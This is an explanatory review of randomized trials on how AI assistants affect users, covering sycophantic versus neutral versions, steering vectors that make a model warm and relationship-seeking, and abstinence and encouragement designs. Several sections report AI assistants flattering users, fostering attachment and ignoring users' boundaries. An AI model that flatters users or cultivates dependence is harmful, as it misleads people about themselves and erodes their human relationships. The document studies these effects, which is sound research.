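In a panel survey, people choose which assistant they use. In the trials below, researchers build several versions of one assistant and randomly assign people to them. Suppose one version praises users' ideas and another stays neutral. If people who use the first version end up with a higher opinion of themselves, on average, than people who use the second, the praise is the likely reason.

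This design measures only the difference between versions. If both versions made people more confident in their writing by the same amount, the trial would show no effect, because everyone in it had an assistant.

### Building the versions

Most researchers create the versions with a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user doesn't see. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used one to make GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it actively affirmed users' views and reasoning. The neutral version took two steps, because language models tend to affirm people even without instructions to do so. The model first wrote a reply with no instruction about taking sides, and a second step removed any validating language. For a challenging version, the researchers added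 a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

Akbulut and colleagues varied how much information the assistant had about its user. One version started each conversation afresh, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third received a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire about their life, habits and personality.

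Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied both the version of ChatGPT and the topic of conversation. Participants typed to ChatGPT, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. They also received a personal topic each day, received a non-personal one, or talked about anything they liked, which made nine groups in all. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* analyses the same 28-day trial.

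Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list of their own, a steering vector, that pushes the model towards humour, claims of feelings and other ways of building a relationship with the user. They then added it at one layer:

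a′ = a + λv

Here a is the model's normal representation, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model's replies are warm and relationship-seeking, at 0 they are unchanged, and at −1 they are cold and formal.

| Trial | People | Schedule | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, or no AI |
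| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 1 conversation a day for 5 days | No personal information, memory of earlier conversations, or questionnaire summary |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text, neutral voice or expressive voice; personal, non-personal or open-ended topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory |

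### Checking that the versions differ

If the version of an assistant designed to flatter people flatters them no more than the comparison version does, a trial that finds no effect can't show whether flattery has one. Researchers therefore run manipulation checks to test whether the versions differ as intended. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their versions before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how far their assistant had validated or challenged them. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 297 people rated conversations at different doses. The model seemed warmer and more sociable at higher doses, and it remained about as coherent.

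The versions also have to stay different when users ask them to change, for example by telling a formal assistant to talk like a close friend. Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests and found that models following a system prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. They report this for λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any dose in the trial, so the milder versions that participants used may have shifted more.

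Participants' impressions are useful but can mislead. When Kirk and colleagues asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose assistant had a memory answered 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 for the others. But among assistants without a memory, participants rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking the conversations. In the 28-day trial, a language model classed 43.1% of conversations in the personal-topic group as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group.

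The versions may also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. Steering the model towards relationships raised its score on tests of sycophancy from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some apparent effects of warmth may be effects of agreement. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a classifier flagged 14.2% of the expressive voice version's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% of the text version's, so a difference between voice and text may have little to do with sound.

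Akbulut and colleagues found that on the first day, users of the version with a memory were already less inclined to follow its advice than users of the plain version (d = −0.35), even though its memory was still empty. The likely cause of this unintended difference is the system prompt, which contained instructions about personalising that the plain version lacked. By the end, participants recognised both personalised versions as more personal (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the questionnaire).

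### Analysing the answers

When participants answer the same question after every conversation, researchers usually fit a mixed model. A simple one for two versions is

y_it = b0 + b1·S_i + b2·t + b3·S_i·t + u_i + e_it

where y_it is person i's answer after t further conversations, with t = 0 for the first. S_i is 1 for the version of interest and 0 for the comparison version. The coefficient b1 is the gap between the versions at the first conversation, b2 is the change per conversation with the comparison version, and b3 is how much the gap changes each time. As in the EMA model, u_i stands for lasting differences between people and e_it for everything else.

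Kirk and colleagues used a more elaborate model of this kind for ratings of how engaging the assistant was. At the first conversation, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones (b1 = 11). Ratings then fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones (b2 = 0.19, b3 = −0.36). After 19 more conversations, the gap was 11 − 0.36 × 19, or about 4 points. A trial with a single conversation would have found a gap nearly three times as large as the one that remained after four weeks.

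For outcomes measured only before and after, researchers regress the final score on the version and the starting score:

y_i,post = a + c·S_i + g·y_i,pre + e_i

Suppose that people with a sycophantic assistant rate their own writing at 52 on average before the trial and 55 after it, while the neutral group goes from 50 to 51. The first group finishes 4 points higher, but it also started 2 points higher by chance. If g = 0.6, meaning that 60% of a difference in starting scores usually remains at the end, the starting difference accounts for 1.2 of the 4 points, and the estimated effect c is 2.8. Comparing the groups' average gains would instead give 2, because that method assumes the whole starting difference would have lasted.

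Researchers have to measure starting scores before the treatment begins. Fang and colleagues measured the starting scores for emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. If one version had made people dependent during that week, the analysis would treat some of the effect as a pre-existing difference.

The trials also use different standard deviations to calculate d. For repeated outcomes, Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of people's average answers. Akbulut and colleagues divide by the much smaller standard deviation that remains after their model accounts for each person's usual level. Akbulut and colleagues report that closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points a day, or d = 0.19. Judging by their standard errors, people's usual levels have a standard deviation of roughly 1.7, so Ibrahim and colleagues' method would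 give a d of about 0.09.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues had participants choose from 16 prompts about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because they wanted topics on which flattery could do harm. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version (d = 0.20). They did not spend noticeably less time with others. The gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

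Self-image hardly differed between participants who used the sycophantic version and those who used the neutral one. The effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong, was d = 0.01, and the effect on how participants rated themselves against the average person was d = 0.06. Users of the sycophantic version rated themselves slightly higher against specific people in their lives (d = 0.11), but this could be due to chance (p = 0.080).

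These results contrast with the experiments described earlier, in which brief political conversations with validating chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average. One reason may be the topic, since agreement about politics may flatter people more than agreement about a skipped night's sleep. Another may be that the short-term effect fades rather than builds up. A small lasting effect is still possible, because the reported p-value for the comparison with the average person (0.263) implies a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.17.

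*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could cultivate humility. It randomly assigned 400 Americans to either one conversation designed to do this through Socratic questions or an unrelated conversation of the same length. Of these, 346 answered all three surveys, the last of them 14 days later. The paper concluded that this kind of dialogue can change humility. If the two trials measured humility in similar ways, the stability of the trait doesn't explain why three weeks of flattery in the other trial didn't lower it.

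Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible explanation for the drop in social satisfaction, that a sycophantic assistant persuades people that their friends are in the wrong. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. The researchers think instead that the assistant raised the standard by which people judge human company. With the neutral version, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic version the difference was only 0.13. If the researchers are right, the lower ratings are partly a response shift. Dora's friends may be as good company as before, but she now expects more of them.

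### Five days of personal advice

In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness both rose by 0.14 points a day, and personalisation made no detectable difference to the increase. Personalisation also made little difference to self-efficacy, or how capable people felt. After adjustment for starting scores, people whose assistant had a memory ended 0.05 points below users of the plain version, and those whose assistant had the questionnaire summary ended 0.001 points below.

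After the five days, participants also agreed more strongly that it is acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot (up 0.74 points) and to seek friendship (0.47), care (0.45) or advice (0.17) from one. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these increases could have other causes, such as answering the questions a second time.

Random assignment does support one comparison, between the personalised versions and the plain version. By the end, users of the personalised versions were less convinced that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, by 0.22 points with memory and 0.15 points with the questionnaire summary. These analyses were exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, so another trial should repeat them before anyone relies on the result.

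### Voices and topics over 28 days

The main outcomes of the 28-day trial were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Fang and colleagues report that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The differences in loneliness were very small, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

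These estimates come from models that hold daily minutes of use constant, which weakens the comparison between randomly assigned groups. Nobody assigned the minutes, and they depended on the version. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so six minutes a day is typical for a voice user but a lot for a text user. If people who use their version unusually heavily tend to be lonelier anyway, comparing people with equal minutes will make text look worse even if it doesn't make anyone lonelier. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for minutes, would avoid this problem.

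*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* comes closer to a belief. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human:

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
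| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Adjusted for initial preference, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high with personal topics as with non-personal ones, and 2.25 times as high with open-ended ones. People may have changed their minds about what an AI is good for. In the same paper's shorter experiments, talking to an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience greatly raised people's opinion of its ability to give emotional support (d = 0.91).

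Before the trial, 31.6% of one group and 20.2% of another would have chosen AI. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so dropout and exclusions may have left the groups not fully comparable. Adjusting for initial preference helps but can't remove any other differences that arose in the same way.

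### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Of the four trials, Kirk and colleagues' has the clearest result about a belief that extends beyond the user's own life. On the last day, participants rated from 0 to 100 how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions. They also answered five questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, knows that it exists, feels hurt by insults, and feels pleased by thanks. The analysis compared the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones.

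People with the warm versions rated AI 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on being conscious, though most participants still believed that it isn't conscious. Discussing emotional topics rather than political ones raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 5.4 points, and giving the assistant a memory raised them by 4.5. On a scale from tool to friend, people with warm versions placed their assistant 14.5 points closer to "friend", but on average they still rated it closer to "tool".

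Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair, but nobody answered the consciousness questions before the trial, so it is unclear how much of the 4.9-point difference comes from warm versions strengthening the belief and how much from cold versions weakening it. The difference between ordinary products is also probably smaller. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaves like their model at λ = 0.28. If the belief rises linearly with λ, going from 0 to 0.28 would add only about 0.9 points.

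A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the assistant, and the warm versions had no clear effect on whether they thought AI was conscious (0.9 points, p = 0.403). Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief changes only with repeated interactions. But this group answered about a month after its session, while the daily users answered on the day of their last conversation, so one conversation might have an effect that fades within a month. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking some people right after a single conversation and some daily users a month after their last one.

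Kirk and colleagues also assigned some participants to discuss UK policies with an AI that argued in favour of them, and to rate their support before and after each conversation. The study also included weekly discussions of moral dilemmas. The paper leaves the results of these tasks for a separate publication, so it doesn't report whether support for the policies changed. The policy ratings could show whether a month of arguments changes opinions more than a single conversation does.

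### From the study's assistant to people's own

The assistant in a study may differ from the one people use at home. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal calculations they could change, so they used Llama 3.1, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a study's chatbot with the products people use at home. The researchers recruited 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai, who first rated their own companion on 22 measures, such as how intelligent it seemed and how attached they were to it. Participants then talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and rated it in the same way. By the fourth week, 84 people remained.

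People who had rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly. They may have carried over habits and expectations from using their companion, although some people give higher ratings to everything. In the first week, the two had similar average ratings on most measures. The new chatbot fell clearly behind in the second week, then began to catch up.

Hwang and colleagues report that 16 of the 22 measures "converged", meaning that the gap had started to shrink. Nine measures still differed significantly in the fourth week. Relationship intensity, one of the 16, was still 0.81 points lower for the study's chatbot on a seven-point scale. The people who liked the study's chatbot least may also have been the most likely to drop out, which would narrow the gap even if nobody came to like it more.

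The researchers conclude that a few early sessions with a plain chatbot can show a good deal about how people see their own companion. They recommend following people for longer when testing a new feature, because early answers may mostly reflect what people are used to. That advice seems sound for ratings of a chatbot. But all 22 measures concern the chatbot or the user's relationship with it, so the study can't show whether a plain chatbot would change users' other beliefs as much as their own companion does.

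An assistant's effect may also depend on whether people chose to use it. In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. They found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable than the human only if they had chosen the AI, even though its replies were equally empathetic either way. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A trial that assigns this version to everyone in a group averages its effect over people who would choose it and people who wouldn't. The effect on those who use such an assistant by choice may be larger or smaller than this average.

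Researchers could get closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning participants custom instructions for the assistant they already use. Participants would keep their own topics, chat history and usual app, and only the tone of the replies would change. But they could delete the instructions at any time, so the researchers would need to see some of the conversations to know which version each person had used.

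## Trials that change how much people use an assistant

To learn what a person would believe if they used an assistant less, or not at all, researchers have to change how much people use one. Comparing two versions of an assistant doesn't show this. Some researchers assign one group to use an assistant and the other to do a different activity. In an encouragement design, researchers ask a random half of the participants to use an assistant more, or less, and make no request of the others.

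Researchers can ask people to talk to an assistant every day for a month, but they can't make them do it. Some will forget or lose interest, and some people in the comparison group will talk to one every day anyway.

### The effect of being asked

Researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect in these trials, the difference between the assigned groups whether or not people did what they were asked. It measures the effect of the request, which is usually smaller than the effect of using the assistant.

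Suppose 70% of the people in the encouraged group talk to an assistant daily, and so do 30% of the others. The request has raised daily use by 40 percentage points. If nobody does the opposite of what they are asked, both groups contain the same three kinds of people:

| Kind of person | Share | Daily use if asked | Daily use if left alone | Effect of being asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it anyway | 30% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
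| Uses it only if asked | 40% | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| Doesn't use it either way | 30% | No | No | 0 |

The effects here are in standard deviations. Averaged over everybody, the effect of being asked is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Researchers see only the 0.10 and work backwards:

effect among people moved to use it = intention-to-treat effect / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁, the share of the encouraged group who use the assistant, is 0.70, and p₀, the share of the other group who do, is 0.30, so the result is 0.10 / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25. Dividing doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it also widens the confidence interval. A 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.18 becomes one from 0.05 to 0.45.

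The calculation also assumes that one participant's assignment doesn't affect another's answers, and that the request affects people only by changing whether they use the assistant. The second assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose the researchers also ask the encouraged group to keep a daily log, and that thinking about their day for the log shifts their answers by 0.04 even if they never open the assistant. Then only 0.06 of the effect comes from use, so the correct estimate is 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15.

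Errors in measuring use also change the estimate. If people exaggerate and only 50% of the encouraged group really talked to the assistant daily, the request turned 20% of people into daily users instead of 40%, and the effect on them was 0.50. The measure of use also has to capture the change that the request causes. Someone who goes from two conversations a day to four counts in the table as using it anyway, although the request may well have affected them.

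Comparing the group left alone with only those who kept up their daily conversations would avoid the division but lose the benefit of random assignment. If lonely people are the most likely to keep talking to an assistant for a month, those who kept going would be lonelier than the comparison group even if the conversations had no effect.

### A month of personal conversations in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports one of the largest trials of this kind. The researchers encouraged one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The encouraged group could choose any tool and talk for as long as they liked about their day, feelings, goals or worries. The control group carried on using AI as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of them in the encouraged group, according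 to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), published before the trial began, set out two competing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people sort out their feelings and return to their friends in a better state, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems and replace time with other people. The plan made the intention-to-treat effect the main result, adjusting for each person's answer at the start. It grouped the outcomes into three families (well-being, relationships, and time with others) and specified a correction for the number of tests within each. Fixing these choices in advance matters in a trial with more than a dozen outcomes.

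| Outcome | Question | Encouraged group compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | One rating, 0–10 | Lower |
| Loneliness | Three short items and one 0–10 rating | Higher |
| Depressed mood | How depressed people felt yesterday, 0–10 | Higher |
| Dinners alone | Number in the past 7 days | More |
| Seeing friends and relatives | Number of meetings in the past 7 days | Less |
| Pleasantness of personal AI conversations | One rating, 0–10 | Higher |

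The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. They could be small, because the researchers planned the trial to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2, that would be 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. The abstract also says the request raised social and emotional use of AI "substantially" but doesn't say by how much, so readers can't use it to work out the effect on the people whose behaviour changed.

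The count of dinners is the most persuasive of these outcomes. A month of talking to a patient chatbot could change what someone means by "lonely", but probably not what they count as a dinner alone. Using French survey data, Prati and Senik (2026) found in *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire* that the number of meals people share correlates strongly with life satisfaction, loneliness and depression. The rating of the conversations is the least persuasive outcome, because only people who had talked to an AI about personal matters could give one, and those in the control group had chosen to do so.

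Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which could leave people less inclined to call somebody or go out. The researchers asked participants who had discussed a conflict how much the AI had taken their side. But the effect may have little to do with AI, because the encouraged group spent part of every day focusing on their feelings and worries, and writing about them in a notebook might have had the same effect.

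The survey itself may also have contributed. In the first wave of the trial's *Questionnaire*, people rate their loneliness before answering questions about AI, but in the second wave they rate it afterwards. Those who have used AI in the past four weeks are also asked how often they turned to it for friendly conversation when nobody was available to talk. More people in the encouraged group will have answered that question, shortly before rating their loneliness. If it reminded them of being alone, the request to use AI raised their loneliness ratings other than through their conversations with it. The question is very unlikely to have made them eat dinner alone more often, though.

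The control group had a daily task too, which was to note whether they had talked to an AI about something personal. Giving both groups a log makes them more alike, but the daily reminder may have led some of the control group to try such a conversation, which would make the measured effect smaller.

The trial did not measure participants' beliefs about the world or their own abilities. Its closest measure was a yes-or-no question about whether they had somebody they could rely on.

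### What the comparison group does instead

Comparing assistant users with a group that carries on as usual measures the effect of the assistant together with the effect of taking up any new activity. Giving the comparison group its own task can isolate the assistant's effect, but the result then depends on the task.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both tasks involve typing alone on a website or app that rewards people for coming back, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from screen time or a new daily habit.

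Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session and earned a bonus for doing the task on at least five days a week. Both groups averaged 6.6 days. With compliance this high, the intention-to-treat effect is close to the effect of the activity.

Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and place in the community. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. After one week and after two, the chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano describe the earlier difference as a rise among the chatbot users, but an absorbing puzzle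 could instead have made the players want company less.

The researchers also gave participants the Rosenberg self-esteem scale four times, so this is one of the few trials to track self-image while some people have an assistant and others don't. They used the scores to identify vulnerable participants and to predict who would see the chatbot as humanlike, but they report no comparison of self-esteem between the groups. Their data are public, so another researcher could make that comparison.

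The paper puts more weight on the finding that people who saw more humanlike qualities in Replika also said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). But nobody assigned people to see the chatbot as humanlike. A weaker correlation also appeared among those who had played word games (0.33), so some people may simply give high ratings to whatever they are asked about. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike did not score differently on social health, so this is another case where people's own account of an effect does not match their repeated answers.

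Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, compared assigned use with usual use. For five weeks in 2024, 89 people spent at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about matters such as stress, health or a difficult relationship. Another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. These counts exclude the roughly one quarter of participants who dropped out.

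Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the assigned group and 28% in the other, a difference of 33 percentage points (p = 0.035). Perceived empathy rose by 26 percentage points more in the assigned group. The change in dependence on AI did not differ significantly between the groups. The percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because a move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a rise of 100%. At the end, 40% of the assigned group agreed that they felt attached to their assistant.

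The assigned group answered questions about the assistant they had been using, while the usual-use group answered questions about AI in general. People may feel attached to a particular chatbot more easily than to AI in general, so some of the gap could come from the wording. The assigned group also received a paid subscription where one existed, and spent more than twice as many hours on the study.

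In the final survey, participants rated the statement "I developed negative self-perception and loss of autonomy due to my AI use" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The assigned group averaged 1.16 and the others 1.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the item combines two separate changes, relies on participants to identify the cause, and cannot record an improvement. Weekly ratings of a simpler statement, such as "I am good at handling difficult conversations", would have shown more.

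UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues used two comparison groups. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either chatted every day with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students who texted a person became less lonely and, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, felt less isolated at the end than the journal writers. Sam's users were as lonely at the end as the journal writers.

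Sam did improve students' mood more than the journal did, and its messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages. Li suggests that the chatbot users missed the chance to support somebody in return. This fits the finding that students were more likely to answer empathy with empathy when texting a person. But those texting a person also gained a possible friend at their own university. A trial could test Li's idea by pairing students with someone they have no prospect of meeting.

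The journal helps address the question the French trial left open. If thinking about one's life every day were enough to make people lonelier, a journal and a chatbot would both have that effect, and comparing them would cancel it out. But a one-sentence journal entry is a weak substitute for a conversation. The students were also in an unusual situation, since, as senior author Elizabeth Dunn points out, they have many opportunities to meet people. She adds that companions might be more useful to isolated older adults.

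| Trial | Assistant group | Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | A daily personal conversation with any AI tool | Usual use, with a daily note | Adding personal conversations to an ordinary month |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika for 10 minutes a day | Word games for 10 minutes a day | Chatting with a companion instead of playing a game |
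| Chandra and colleagues | Emotional and social topics for 10 minutes a day | Usual use | Adding emotional use of an assigned product |
| Li and colleagues | A daily chat with Sam | A fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | A chatbot instead of a person, or instead of brief writing |

These differences may explain some of the disagreement about loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes companions as more effective than other common ways of using technology to feel less lonely, such as watching videos. That is compatible with Li's result, because a chatbot can reduce loneliness more than a video does but less than a classmate does.

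The same would apply to a belief. Suppose people who discuss the news with an assistant for a month become 5 points more favourable to nuclear power, while those left alone move by 1 point, those who read a newspaper for the same time by 4, and those who discuss the news with a colleague by 6. The assistant's effect is 4 points compared with the first group, 1 compared with the second and −1 compared with the third. The first figure is the relevant one for Dora if she would otherwise have read nothing, and the second is if the assistant has replaced her newspaper.

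"Usual use" also changes over time. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues could fill more than half of each group with people who used AI less than once a week. As more people take up assistants, a group told to continue as usual will contain more daily users, and asking the other group to use an assistant will increase its use by less.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people who already use an assistant to give it up for a while. Economists developed the approach for social media. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, 2020) was followed by other experiments in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram. People who stay away from social media can end up socializing more offline and feeling better, according to the summary in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and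 colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar experiment with AI.

The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The one-day group serves as the comparison, a design taken from earlier social media experiments. Because everyone gives something up, people in the comparison group have less reason to guess what the researchers hope to find, or to leave because they missed out. Even so, 26% of the one-day group left before the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

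A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants in the two-week group received $80 if they abstained, and those in the one-day group received $5.71. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
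|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Feeling competent | No significant difference at the end | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | No significant difference at the end | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The figures are differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Dividing the first figure, −0.10, by the compliance rate, 0.81, gives about −0.12. This probably overcorrects, because it treats somebody who sent one message on the tenth day as if they had never stopped using the assistant.

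People in the two-week group also saw more people in person, and some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and using AI less overall made them less lonely. This extends the French trial's finding that more personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

The rise in competence is the closest any of these trials comes to showing a changed self-image. Oddly, it appeared only after people could use AI again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop. It is also possible that people felt capable because they had managed two weeks without AI and earned $80 for it. If so, the assignment worked partly through the challenge itself, which researchers could test by paying a third group to give up something unrelated, such as chocolate, for two weeks.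 The follow-up covered only 442 of the 625 people.

A small diary study shows why feelings of competence might rise or fall. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten students and workers in South Korea, all frequent users, to go without AI for four working days and write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use it. One participant described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Others took more pride in their work because it felt like their own. A student who usually had ChatGPT correct her emails to her professor decided that her English didn't have to be perfect.

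Her standard had changed, so a higher rating of her own English that week could have been a response shift. The study had ten participants, selected partly on how dependent they were, and no comparison group, so it can't show how common any of these reactions is. Its results are still a reason to ask people in an abstinence trial about their standards as well as their abilities.

Giving up an assistant also doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting to use one, because someone who has built their working day around it loses more by stopping than they would have missed had they never tried it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the reduction did not depend on how much time they spent using it each day. The trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it provides little evidence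 about those who would refuse.

With beliefs, the difference between starting and stopping could be larger still. Dora can stop using her assistant today and still remember what it told her about power stations. Suppose regular conversations have moved her from 40 to 47 and keep her there, and that half of any shift fades after four weeks without them. After two weeks without the assistant, she would be at about 45. A trial would find an effect of 2 points, although the assistant had moved her by 7. To find the other 5 points, researchers would have to keep people away from their assistants for months, or start with people who have not used one before.

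## Records of use and the limits privacy sets

If Dora's support for nuclear power rises by 7 points in a month, researchers will want to know what her assistant told her about it. It may have argued for new reactors, against them, or never mentioned them. Researchers also need to know how much she used the assistant, either to check that she followed a trial's instructions or to compare her with lighter users.

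People estimate their own use badly. Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha (2025), in *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement*, cite research on screen time in which fewer than 10% of estimates came within 5% of the logged figure, and some people overestimated by more than 60%. With AI, people may underreport their use instead. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, cite evidence that they do so because they worry about how it looks.

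Errors in reported hours make the effect of use look smaller, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose each extra hour a week with an assistant moves a belief by 1 point, and half of the variation in reported hours is random error. An analysis of reported hours will then find an effect of only about half a point per hour.

If two groups misreport their AI use differently, their reports can show a false difference between them. Two weeks after the AI abstinence trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported spending less time on it than people who had given it up for a day (−0.43 standard deviations). Of the 442 people who answered, 326 also shared their ChatGPT usage records, which showed no significant difference in minutes, messages or sessions. Perhaps people who had managed the full two weeks liked to think they had cut down. But the records cover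 only ChatGPT and are too noisy to refute the reports. The estimated difference in minutes was −0.11, with a p-value of 0.80, which implies a 95% interval from about −1.0 to 0.8.

### From a question to a transcript

Researchers can record use in five main ways, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

| Record | What it contains | Who sees it | Link to survey answers | What is missing |
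|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Days or hours of use | Researchers | Direct | What the assistant said |
| Screenshots | Times of use, or passages the participant picks | Researchers | Direct | The rest of the conversation |
| Study-run interface | Every message sent through it | Researchers, and usually the company that supplies the model | Direct | Use of other assistants |
| Donated history | Months or years of conversations | Researchers, and sometimes a data company | Possible if researchers keep a code for each person | Deleted chats, other assistants, people who refuse |
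| Company logs | Every conversation on one product | The company's software, sometimes its staff | Only the company can make it | Most facts about the user, and outside checks |

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) asked 647 people on how many days in the past two weeks they had used a chatbot. Someone who looks up a recipe every day and someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would both answer 14. It also asked on how many days they had used a chatbot to write messages to others. A study of political beliefs could ask on how many days people had discussed the news with one.

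Screenshots can confirm that a session took place, as in the trial that compared Replika with word games, or preserve part of a conversation, as in the diary study of Chinese patients. Participants decide what to include, so they probably won't include an argument that changed their minds without their noticing.

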